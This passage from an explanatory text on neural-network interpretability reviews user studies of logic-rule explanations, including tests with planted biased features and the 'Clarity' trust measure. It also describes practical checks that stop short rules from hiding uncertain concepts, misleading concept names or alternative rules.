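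Even a reader who applies a rule correctly will mispredict the network's output when the rule disagrees with the network. One of Barbiero and colleagues' intensive-care formulas agreed with its network 79% of the time. If a reader applied it correctly in 92.6% of cases, as in the experiment by Booth and colleagues, and the reader's errors were independent of the formula's, the reader would correctly predict the network's output about 75% of the time.

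*Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022) tested prediction more directly. Three native English speakers read explanations of a network's sentiment judgements, then labelled the texts themselves. Their labels matched the network's more closely with logic rules than with explanations based on linear regression. They also matched more closely when the network was more confident. Three readers are too few to show how well people in general would do.

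The best evidence that discrete rules help people notice errors comes from Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification*. They trained a classifier that tags programming questions to associate the word "add" with the language C#, which was a mistake. They then surveyed 26 students and researchers, 23 of whom had experience in computer science or machine learning. The respondents saw logic rules and also explanations from LIME, a popular method that gives each word an importance score:

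| Task | Correct with rules | Correct with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Find the word that the classifier should ignore | 22 of 26 | 16 of 26 |
| Choose the classifier that works better on new data | 19 of 26 | 13 of 26 |

In the second task, the respondents chose between two classifiers, so their score with LIME was no better than guessing. But they knew to look for a bad word or a worse classifier, whereas people who use a network in practice may not suspect a fault. For explanations of single answers, the respondents found rules no easier to understand than LIME.

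Faults may be much harder to find in more complex logic. In *STL* (2023), people had to judge whether a formal specification guaranteed that a robot's plan would win a game. According to MIT News, the researchers concluded that such specifications do not seem to be interpretable by humans. They describe events over time, so they are harder to read than a DNF rule about concepts. But checking one is similar to checking an extracted rule, because the reader has to consider every case it allows.

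In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) studied whether people trust a model's individual answers. They showed each of 50 participants 30 images, each with a list of the concepts the model had marked as active and a number for each concept's contribution. The lists were not logical rules. Participants rated how likely the model was to be right, from −2 (almost surely wrong) to 2 (almost surely right), and each method's trust score was its average rating.

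The researchers compared trust with a measure they call Clarity:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive, and precision is the share of active concepts that are really present. Clarity is a harmonic mean, so one low value pulls the score down. Trust had a correlation of 0.97 with clarity, 0.94 with precision alone and −0.47 with accuracy. The reported p-values imply that these correlations rest on only eight methods, and the one for accuracy was not statistically significant.

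The trust score doesn't measure whether people notice errors. If participants rated every answer from a model as "likely right", the score would be 1 whether the model was right 90% or 50% of the time. The correlations therefore show that people trust models whose active concepts are correct, but not that people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

None of these experiments gave people hard and soft versions of the same concept model. The study by Skirzynski and colleagues comes closest, but it compared two ways of writing one model. So it is unclear whether rounding the concepts itself helps readers, or whether a short list of soft scores would work just as well.

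### What a short rule can hide

A rule looks the same whether its concepts scored 0.51 or 0.99, so it helps to show the scores beside the literals, as in "spur (0.52) AND narrowed (0.97)". A program can also flip each concept that is close to its threshold and warn the reader if the answer changes. Flipping "spur" would change the answer here, so a radiologist should check for the bone spur again before relying on it. The scores need to be calibrated, or 0.97 may overstate how often the network is right.

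The names of the concepts can also be misleading. Panousis and Marcos compared these two models on bird photographs:

| Model | Species accuracy | Precision of active concepts | Accuracy over all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | 83.2% | 15.3% | 78.5% |
| Model with the highest Clarity | 77.5% | 53.8% | 90.2% |

About 85% of the concepts that the first model marked as active were absent according to the annotations. Its accuracy over all concepts doesn't show this, because most concepts are absent from any one photograph. A designer can find these errors by checking only the active concepts against labels for individual images. Without such labels, the designer can show people random images in which a concept is active and ask what the images share before revealing the concept's name. The images should be random because the strongest examples may make the concept look more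 consistent than it is.

Leaving out negations can help or mislead, depending on the reason. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a network tags a question as C# because it mentions ".NET", although the word "C#" is missing. The original method gives "NOT C# AND .NET", which suggests that the missing word counted in favour of the tag. Their revised method reverses each literal in turn and drops those whose reversal makes the tag more likely, which leaves ".NET". Dropping negations just to save space is riskier, because it can make the rules for two classes appear to conflict, as in the mutagenicity example. A program can check for this by running the rule exactly as printed and counting how often it gives a different result from the full version.

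The choice of literals and clauses can determine whether a rule reveals a fault in the model. Jain and colleagues trained biased models that relied on planted features, then checked whether each method's rules exposed those features. The revised method, which also searches more thoroughly for the best set of clauses, succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 10% for the original. With a stronger bias, the revised method succeeded in 95% of runs and the original in 55%.

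Finally, readers who see only one printed rule can't tell whether others fit equally well. If some rows of a truth table never occur, several rules can tie for shortest, as the two five-literal rules for even digits do. A program can print the alternatives and the combinations of concepts on which they disagree. Retraining can also produce a different rule, as it did for Barbiero and colleagues. Repeating the training with different random seeds and parts of the data shows which concepts recur. A rule that changes between runs may still describe its own network correctly, so an engineer checking that network can use it. A doctor who wants to learn about the disease should give more weight to concepts that appear in most runs.
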